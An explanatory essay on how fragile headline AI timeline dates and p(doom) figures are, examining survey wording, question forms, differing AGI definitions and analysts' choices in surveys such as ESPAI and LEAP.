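# How fragile are headline statistics about AI timelines and catastrophe probabilities?

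## What are the headline numbers, and what would make one fragile?

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence usually reach the public as single numbers. Some are AI timelines, which forecast when AI will reach a stated level of ability, mostly as the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of it. Others are values of p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Journalists and policy papers repeat these headline statistics, often without the question the forecasters were answering.

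Four figures cited in late 2026 illustrate the range of forecasts. Two are dates from AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one, from the spring round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives a much earlier one for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The other two figures concern extinction. One is an estimate by superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The other comes from a public statement by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, covered by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), among other reports.

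| Subject | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2050 | LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
| AI killing all humans within a decade | above 10% | Hubinger, in CBS News, September 2026 |

### Where such figures come from

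The oldest kind of source is the survey, in which researchers ask a large group the same questions. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 2023 median for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 median, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Respondents to such surveys know the technology first-hand, but none has a track record of forecasting AGI, and people who expect little of AI may be less likely to make a career of it.

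LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, surveys the same people repeatedly, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, the experts' mean forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in the panel's membership cannot explain the rise, because the comparison includes only people who answered both times. If two separate surveys had different respondents, that difference could explain a change in the mean.

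On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, anyone can make a prediction and revise it at any time, and the site rewards accuracy with scores or market winnings. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved, most of which were short-term. But platforms have to narrow "AGI" to a concrete event that somebody can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates.

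Computed models derive a date from inputs such as trends in computing power. In the original version of the AI Futures Project's model, the target was an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The modellers estimated how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the target, and that a dispute over the shape of the trend can lead to "vastly different predictions". Still, a model's assumptions are explicit, so critics can examine them. The 2027 figure in the table is the forecasters' overall judgement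 after consulting several models, so it is only partly computed.

The last source is individual statements made in interviews and on social media. The speaker answers no questionnaire, often gives no definition and sometimes no deadline, and alone decides what to count.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a newer kind of source, a dashboard on which a group of AI models search the web and submit their own probabilities of catastrophe each week.

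### The dispute of September 2026

Individual statements, such as the one behind the last row of the table, get the most attention. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of superintelligence. The same day Hubinger, who leads alignment research there (work on making AI systems behave as intended), wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger also called current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but that part was repeated less widely.

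Support came quickly from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Chivers (2026) quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Loss of control is a different event from extinction, and Christiano gave no percentage in the quoted remarks.

Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objected that nobody has a formula for the odds of an AI apocalypse and that percentages make hunches look like measurements. The estimates Wright collected support this fairly well: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%; Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI, 5% to 50%; and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, 70%. Hubinger once put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. Other sceptics suspected that such estimates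 were marketing, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the staff were simply scared.

Even people who give numbers may have little confidence in them. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave an estimate of 10% to 20% and in the same interview called any such estimate "a wild guess". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) draws on the forecasting research of Philip Tetlock to explain the difficulty. Tetlock's remedy for vague prophecy was to define a measurable event, set a deadline and wait, but waiting is no use when the event is human extinction. Harford saw some promise in forecasting smaller losses, of money or of lives, because people can observe those and learn from them. In *How worried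 should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, declined to argue for any position on the risk but thought the stakes were high enough to want many people working on the question.

The critics are right that no formula exists, but their objection applies equally to the low figures. The superforecasters' 0.38% is also a judgement rather than a measurement, despite its two decimal places. They did have a fixed question and a procedure for combining many answers, which Hubinger's post lacked.

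The statement changed as people repeated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gave the claim as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. One of Amodei's estimates also changed when it was repeated. His 10% to 25%, which Scribner gives as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", dates from 2023. In September 2025, Axios reported, Amodei separately put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated that second figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and compared it with an expert estimate of 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe.

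### Reading a forecast spread over years

A careful forecast of a date is really a set of probabilities, one for each year. The usual way to write it down is a cumulative distribution function, or CDF, a curve that gives for each year the probability that the event has happened by then:

F(t) = probability that the event happens by the end of year t

The curve can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The LEAP experts' answers on AGI give three points on such a curve: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A percentile is the year in which the curve reaches a given probability, so the 25th percentile here is 2039 and the 75th is 2065. The 50th percentile, 2050, is called the median, and it is the year that headlines report.

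The median need not be the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades. The most likely year (the mode) is then 2027, while the median could fall well into the 2030s. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a similar case. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

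There is a further catch in the LEAP figure. The panel first gave a probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and the median expert said 80%. (Strictly, the event was that most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists.) The dates assume that it does arrive. Take one imaginary forecaster whose answers equal the panel's medians. To remove the assumption, multiply each point on the curve by 0.8:

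- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

This forecaster gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. The adjusted curve reaches 50% in the year the original reached 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625), which is about 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points. The same answers therefore support both "2050" and "about 2057", and the person writing the summary decides which to print.

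The extinction figures in the table can be compared at the same deadline because a CDF cannot fall. Anyone who gives AI more than a 10% chance of killing everybody by 2036 must also give it more than 10% by 2100. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 0.38%, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 26. A common definition would not close the gap, because the XPT's definition of extinction included a population below 5,000, which is easier to reach than the death of every human being. The remaining explanations are differences in who answered and in what they had seen by 2022 or by 2026.

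It is less clear how much the forecasters really disagree about dates. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date is for the point at which a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, and AGI as LEAP defines it could come later. But they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The typical LEAP expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even though LEAP's definition only requires an AI to beat strong professionals.

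### Forking paths

Choosing whether to print 2050 or 2057 is a small example of what Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called "researcher degrees of freedom" in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). These are the defensible choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that can change a result, such as when to stop recruiting participants or which outcome to write up. They warned that a researcher who tries several options and reports the one that works can find statistically significant evidence for almost anything.

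Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken added in 2013 that this problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. The researcher may act in good faith and still choose the analysis in light of the data, so that different data would have led to a different choice. Gelman and Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman stress that the phrase describes how most research is done, including their own, and is not an accusation of misconduct.

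Their example is a 2013 study by Durante and colleagues on whether women's political attitudes vary with fertility over the menstrual cycle, and whether the pattern differs between single women and women in relationships. The researchers had to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile and how to sort the women by relationship status, using a question with ambiguous answer options. In 2016 Steegen and colleagues found other ways the same team had made such decisions in earlier papers, and reran the analysis under 120 to 210 combinations. Each combination is a specification, a complete set of choices that yields one number. Whether the effect was statistically significant depended on the specification.

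Forecasting surveys also involve choices that can change the result: whom to invite, what event to name, whether to ask for a year or a probability, and how to combine several hundred answers into one. Few survey researchers are looking for statistical significance, so the temptation differs from the one in psychology, but readers likewise see the result of only one set of choices.

Some of the variation between paths is harmless. Rohrer and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect different questions to have the same answer. They cite Auspurg's reanalysis of a published set of results that seemed to vary wildly. Once Auspurg fixed the estimand (the exact quantity that a number is meant to estimate), many of the models no longer made sense, and those models had produced much of the variation. So the gap between 2050 and 2027 doesn't by itself prove fragility. But "when will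 human-level AI arrive?" fits many estimands, and a headline seldom specifies one.

### Four things that readers confuse

Sampling error is the difference between the answer a sample gives and the answer the whole population would have given. It shrinks as the sample grows. If n answers are ranked in order, a 95% interval for the median runs roughly from the answer ranked n/2 − √n to the one ranked n/2 + √n. With 100 respondents, that is the 40th to the 60th answer, or the middle 20%. With 2,500, it is the 1,200th to the 1,300th, or the middle 4%. This holds for a random sample. If sceptics are missing from the list of people surveyed, a larger sample from that list won't correct the bias.

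A larger survey can measure disagreement among respondents more accurately, but it does not reduce that disagreement. For example, Scribner cites both Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Each respondent is also unsure. The 2039 to 2065 range in the LEAP results describes how unsure the typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. If every panellist had submitted the same curve, the 26-year range would still be there, and recruiting more panellists would not shrink it. Shear's 5% to 50% range likewise describes one person's uncertainty.

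The remaining problem is dependence on the analyst's choices. A headline number is fragile, as the term is used here, if it changes a lot when someone makes a different but equally defensible choice in producing it. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing of a question, with the definition held fixed, can shift estimated dates by ten to fifteen years. Surveying ten times as many people would give a more precise median under each framing, but it wouldn't remove that gap. Of the problems listed here, a large sample reduces only sampling error, so when a news report cites the number of experts as a reason to trust a date, that number doesn't show that the date would hold up under a different framing.

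A multiverse analysis computes a result under every reasonable set of analytic choices and reports all the results instead of just one. The choices did not matter much if the results are similar, but a spread of decades means the headline number depended on which choices the analyst happened to make.

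## How much does the date depend on which event is named?

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all human work by either 2047 or 2116, depending on which of two similar events the question named (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some of the 2,778 respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their forecast was 2047. Others were asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and their forecast was 2116. Both groups were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as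 sitting on a jury.

The survey software assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question 774. The two questions also produced a similar gap in both earlier rounds.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
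| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2023 survey, full automation of labor (FAOL) is between three and four times as distant as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at both the 10% and 50% levels. Counted from the year of the survey, the 10% dates are 4 years away for HLMI and 14 for FAOL, and the 50% dates are 24 and 93 years away. The gap is much smaller in years at the 10% level, ten rather than 69, but similar in proportion.

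The direction of the trend can also depend on the event. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Some of this difference may be noise, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. From 2022 to 2023 both dates moved earlier, so researchers' timelines shortened in that period by either measure.

The gap is also visible in the raw answers from 2023, before any statistical processing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists these answers. Respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for the probability 20 years ahead gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

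### The dates are in the wrong order

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and in the notation of the previous section its curve should never be the lower one:

F(t) for FAOL ≥ F(t) for HLMI, in every year t

The answers break this rule in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know why it occurs.

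Single occupations show the same reversal. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of the AI researcher's job in 109. Tasks show a milder reversal. In the preprint of the 2023 results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, three years later than the date for machines outperforming humans at every task. Only about 250 people dated each task, so the three-year gap could easily be chance, but the 79-year gap in the Asia-educated group is harder to dismiss.

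### What could explain the gap

The difference may be a pure framing effect, where respondents have one event in mind and the wording changes their answer. Or they may be thinking of two different events. That would explain the observed order only if they understand "task" narrowly, as something like a test item that a machine can be trained to pass, so that "every task" leaves out much of what a job involves.

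A calculation shows how this could happen. If a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Someone might say that such a system can do every task and still not trust it with the job. A respondent with only a few minutes for the question may well misread it this way, although a machine that is better than people at every task should also be at least as reliable as they are.

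The preprint, but not the journal version, describes two more specific misreadings that the researchers came across while testing the questions. People might think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they might take FAOL to mean that employers have adopted the machines, despite the instruction to think of feasibility.

The survey has some evidence against the first of these explanations. Before the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Few jobs in the top two categories depend on manual skill. AI researchers may have thought of their own profession first, but if they saw physical work as the main obstacle, they would probably have named more jobs like electrician and fewer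 like mathematician. The survey has no equally direct test of the adoption reading.

The two sets of questions also differed in their instructions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question were free to allow for a world war or a ban on AI research, which would lower their probabilities. It is possible to estimate how large that allowance would have to be. When Adamczewski reran the original method, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, by which time HLMI had already passed 50%. Suppose that both groups held the same view of AI, and that a disruption, with probability d, would prevent full automation altogether:

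0.20 = (1 − d) × 0.50, so d = 0.60

The 60% is a minimum, because the probability of HLMI by then was above 50%. A disruption that only delayed progress would have to be even more likely. Respondents would have had to think science would more likely than not be derailed by mid-century, which is hard to believe, although the survey never asked them about it. The missing instruction may explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

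The questions asked before FAOL are a more promising explanation for the gap. Respondents first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they had chosen themselves as likely to be among the last automated. Anyone who has just put that job 80 years away cannot consistently put *all* jobs 50 years away. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first, and may have been thinking of ordinary jobs instead of the ones hardest to automate. If so, the FAOL date is the more considered of the two, and 2047 is too early to reflect what researchers believed.

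This explanation fits both the late dates for AI researchers and the early ones for truck drivers, whose job the 2016 respondents expected machines to take over in 10 to 13 years. Using the word "occupation" in a question evidently does not always produce a date in the next century.

Answers to a third question give weak support to the earlier HLMI date instead. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If the same pace continued, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The support is weak because the 19 years is for the median area, while HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

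### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Existing data cannot settle the matter, because the wording, the instruction and the earlier questions always changed together. A new survey could vary them independently:

- the event: every task, or every occupation
- the instruction to assume no major disruption: present, or absent
- questions about specific hard cases beforehand: present, or absent

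That gives eight versions of the question. If the 2,488 people who answered in 2023 had been split evenly among them, each version would have had about 311 respondents, and each of the three comparisons would have been between two groups of 1,244. If the HLMI date moved much closer to 2100 when people were asked about surgeons and AI researchers first, the earlier questions would be the main cause of the gap. If the dates stayed far apart when only the event differed, the cause would be how people understand "task" and "occupation".

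A further group should then answer both questions on one page, with a chance to revise. People who notice that their dates conflict and correct them were treating one event as two, and the correction would show which date they stand by. Others might keep the gap and explain it, for instance by saying that employers will be slow to adopt the machines, which would mean they understood the questions to be about different events.

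### Should the two answers become one?

Adamczewski proposes merging the questions and reporting a single date. Pooling the answers to both, with repeated draws from the smaller FAOL group until the two groups have equal weight, gives a 50% date of 2073. This calculation also averages the respondents differently, so pooling does not explain all of the 26-year shift from 2047.

The argument for pooling is mainly practical. One number will end up in the headlines either way, and if the researchers publish two, readers can pick the one they like. Papers that cite the survey have mostly picked HLMI. Adamczewski adds that the original researchers already pool across question forms by combining people who named a year with people who named a probability. Any objection to pooling on principle would apply to that as well.

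An obvious objection to the 2073 date is that no respondent gave a date for "tasks or occupations", and no event would show the forecast to be right or wrong. The date also depends on the choice to weight the two questions equally. Weighting by the number of answers would count HLMI more than twice as heavily as the other question and make the date earlier. Adding a third question, about some other version of human-level AI, would move it again.

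The comparison with question forms is weak because naming a year and naming a probability both locate points on the same curve for the same event, while HLMI and FAOL may be different events. Pooling the answers is reasonable if the gap is a framing effect and nobody knows which wording distorts more. If only one wording is misleading, the average keeps part of the error, and if respondents had two different events in mind, the average describes neither.

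Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that the proposal improves on earlier practice, and concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable. Adamczewski also prefers to give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 rather than 2073 alone. Readers can see from that range that the date is uncertain, but they can't see the most useful finding, which is that two groups of the same researchers gave answers 69 years apart. Printing both groups' dates would show this and take no more space.

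### What current forecasts mean by AGI

ESPAI at least used the same two definitions each time. Recent forecasts of "AGI" come from people who define it in different ways.

In its spring 2026 round, LEAP required a commercially available system that outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues. The system must do this in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise if workers later improve, perhaps with the help of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date is for this definition. A footnote in the same post defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version has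 a higher standard but no cost limit, and "vast majority" could mean more or less than 90%. Reporting the 2050 date with the footnote's definition would therefore misstate the forecast.

Metaculus defines AGI by a list of tests. Its main AGI question requires one system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on academic and programming benchmarks, and assemble a model car from instructions. A second question, on "weakly general" AI, has an easier list with no physical task.

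Two founders of Google DeepMind use "AGI" for quite different levels of ability. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, a test very few humans would pass. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

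The AI Futures Project names several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An earlier milestone is the Automated Coder, the AI programmer described in the previous section. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The two forecasters share a definition and a model, so neither explains the two-year difference. The table below gives a later forecast, for TED-AI, from the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, after the group had sharply shortened its timelines.

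| Event | Whom or what AI must match or beat | How much of the work | Cost limit | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | human workers | every task | cheaper than people | 50% by 2047 |
| FAOL | human workers | every occupation | cheaper than people | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks | five times human cost | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
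| Metaculus's AGI | fixed tests | a short list, including a model car | none | median about 2033 |
| Legg's minimal AGI | typical person | usual cognitive tasks | none | over 50% before 2028 |
| Hassabis's AGI | full human range | all cognitive abilities | none | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| TED-AI | top experts | virtually all cognitive tasks | none | 35–65% before 2028 (as of November 2026) |

### How far each clause could move a date

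**Every task or most of them.** The 39 single tasks in the 2023 ESPAI allow a rough estimate. Respondents expected 33 of them within ten years, and the preprint gives dates for the remaining six, of 12, 12, 17, 19, 22 and 27 years. If a definition asks for a share of this list, the 50% dates are:

- 33 of 39 tasks (85%): by 2033
- 36 of 39 tasks (92%): by 2040
- all 39 tasks: by 2050 at the earliest

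Requiring all 39 tasks instead of about nine in ten makes the date at least a decade later. The true gap is probably larger, since the date for the last task assumes that the other slow tasks are all completed on time. The list covers only part of the economy, but any definition with the word "every" also depends on its slowest item.

The definitions used by LEAP, Legg, Hassabis and the AI Futures Project exclude physical work, while HLMI and FAOL include it. Excluding it could make the date much earlier if robots lag behind software, but the 2023 respondents didn't expect that lag to be the main obstacle. Only one of their six slowest tasks, wiring a house, was physical. They expected it in 17 years, sooner than writing a good machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems or solving a famous open problem, so removing it would not have changed the date for the whole list. The exclusion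 would make a much larger difference to the dates given by people who now expect AI to master research before manual work.

**Cost.** A system that can do the work but costs 50 times as much as a person would immediately satisfy a definition with no cost limit. If its cost halved every year, it would get under LEAP's limit after 3.3 years, when the cost had fallen tenfold, and become cheaper than a person after 5.6 years. If the cost halved only every three years, these delays would triple to about 10 and 17 years. So a cost limit changes the date little for forecasters who expect rapid price falls and a good deal for those who don't.

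**Reliability.** Most definitions compare AI with people without stating a success rate. If "can do the task" means 99% success per step, the system from the earlier example finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. How many years separate those two levels is an open question, and two forecasters can disagree about it without noticing because the definition states neither rate.

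In ESPAI, a single task counted as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to, so the date can fall before any such system exists. LEAP requires a product on the market and agreement among most of its panellists that AGI has arrived. A system that a company kept for internal use would meet ESPAI's standard but not LEAP's. None of the definitions in the table requires employers to have replaced their staff, though people who read a headline about the automation of all jobs may well think it means that.

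Naming a different event can move the date by about 20 years, even when the forecasters are the same. In one round, LEAP asked about both AGI and when an AI model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts' median was 2050 for AGI and 2030 for the software tasks. Superforecasters gave 2047 and 2028. If the question isn't printed next to the date, a headline about AI "doing a day's expert work" could easily sound like human-level AI.

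Separate surveys about the same event can agree quite well. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh used a question almost identical to the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The ESPAI researchers noted that Walsh's medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 in their own data. The largest difference, eight years, is small compared with the 77 years between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) in the same ESPAI round.

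### Disagreements that definitions cannot explain

Forecasters may give different dates because they are forecasting different events, but comparing the difficulty of those events can show when this isn't the full explanation. If one event is harder than another, its date should be later. So if a forecaster gives the harder event an earlier date than a colleague gives the easier one, the two must disagree about AI itself or have answered under different conditions.

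HLMI is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI in nearly every respect, because it covers every task, includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. LEAP's event is harder only in that it requires a commercial release and the panel's agreement. LEAP's date is still the later one, 2050 against 2047 for HLMI, though the definitions alone would probably make it earlier. It would be later still without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. The surveys were about two and a half years apart and used different respondents and methods, and any of these differences could have affected the dates more than the definitions did.

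The contrast is sharper with TED-AI, which is a harder event. As the previous section noted, the AI Futures Project's forecasters in November 2026 gave it a higher probability of happening before 2028 than the typical LEAP expert gave the easier event of happening by 2039. LEAP's cost limit and its requirement of a commercial release could explain some years of this gap. They could explain all of it only if a system as good as the best human experts took more than a decade to meet them, so most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

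## How much does the date depend on the form of the question?

Researchers can ask about the same event in two ways. A fixed-years question asks how likely the event is within a given time, such as 20 years, while a fixed-probabilities question asks how long it will be until the event reaches a given probability, such as 50%. Both kinds of answer are points on a curve of probability over time, so someone with settled views should give the same curve either way. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the fixed-years answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2057, 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away.

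Grace and colleagues designed the survey to allow this comparison. They randomly assigned half of the respondents to each form for the whole survey. The fixed-probabilities group gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years group gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. If the survey had used only one form, the headline date would have been either 2040 or 2057.

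Those dates come from curves fitted to the answers, but the gap is already there in the raw medians that Adamczewski lists:

| Chance of HLMI within | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | about 23% |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% |
| 40 years | 50% | about 77% |

The two approximate figures are estimated by drawing straight lines between the group's median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. The middle row needs no such estimate, because if a group's median date for a 50% chance is 20 years away, its median probability for that year is also 50%.

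HLMI is an unusually vague event, but ESPAI also asked about something more ordinary, namely when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. The fixed-years group's median probability for 2043 was 50%. If the forms were interchangeable, about half of the other group would have named 2043 or an earlier year as their 50% date, but about 85% did. For 2073 the fixed-years median was 90%, and at least 85% of the other group gave an earlier year as their 90% date. People who got the same form also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the fixed-years answers for 2043 running from 30% to 90%.

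The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Because every round used both forms, the form can't explain why timelines shortened between 2022 and 2023. The change was statistically significant among fixed-probabilities respondents alone. Even the later of the two 2023 dates, 2057, was earlier than the combined 2022 date of 2060. But anyone who compared a fixed-years survey with a later fixed-probabilities survey could find a drop of 17 years even if nobody had changed their mind.

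### Why would the form matter?

Anchoring, the tendency of answers to stay close to a number in the question, is an obvious possible explanation. A respondent who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may take it as a hint about the sensible range. Most of the other group expected machines to match retail salespeople within 20 years, so the hint would push the estimated date later, as happened.

Anchoring on the years offered should make forecasts earlier when people expect an event after the last of those years. Full automation of labor (FAOL) was such an event. The fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 50% chance was 70 years away, while the fixed-years group was offered 10, 20 and 50 years. But the fixed-years group's answers again implied later dates. Its median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, a level the fixed-probabilities group reached after 40 years, so anchoring on the years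 can't be the whole explanation.

People may also stay too close to their own first answer. If they worked through the questions in the listed order, fixed-years respondents began with a low probability for the nearest year and may have raised it too little for later years. Fixed-probabilities respondents began with an early year for the 10% chance and may have added too few years for the higher probabilities. Both errors would shift the dates in the observed direction, for FAOL as well as HLMI. But if this explained the gap, the first answers should agree, and for HLMI they don't. The median respondent reached 10% after ten years in one form and after five in the other.

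A fixed-probabilities question also presupposes that the event will become 90% likely at some point. Someone who sees a 30% chance that it never happens can only enter an absurdly large number. Some ESPAI respondents apparently did, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Others may have assumed that the event does happen, which makes every date earlier. This could matter for HLMI and FAOL, but it is a poor explanation of the difference for retail salespeople, because the median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073 and more than a quarter gave 100%.

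A simple experiment would test the anchoring explanation. One group would give probabilities for 5, 10 and 20 years ahead, and another for 20, 50 and 100. Both groups would answer for year 20, so a difference between those answers could only come from the other years listed or the order of the questions. Reversing the order for half of each group would show which of the two caused it.

### A survey where the gap mostly disappeared

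Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used the same two forms to ask about a different event. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the forms in the median dates (p = 0.88). So the doubling in ESPAI does not appear in every forecasting survey.

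The raw answers agree less well, at least for the end of the century. Researchers who had to name the year when the chance would reach 90% gave a median of 2100, but those who had to give a probability for 2100 gave a median of 70%. The public's answers were further apart, with 90% by 2075 when people named years and only 60% by 2100 when they gave probabilities. For 2034 the order was, if anything, reversed, since researchers who gave probabilities put the chance at 25%, while a straight line between the answers of those who named years gives about 18%. Curves that cross like this can have similar medians and still differ widely at 2100. The fixed-years form also had no date between 2034 and 2100, so the fitted medians depend partly on how the curves filled that 66-year gap.

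The lack of a "never" option probably did matter here. Dreksler and colleagues warn that respondents who were asked to name years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Anyone with that view should put the chance of it happening by any given year at no more than 75%, yet half of the public respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form named 2075 or earlier as the year by which the chance reaches 90%.

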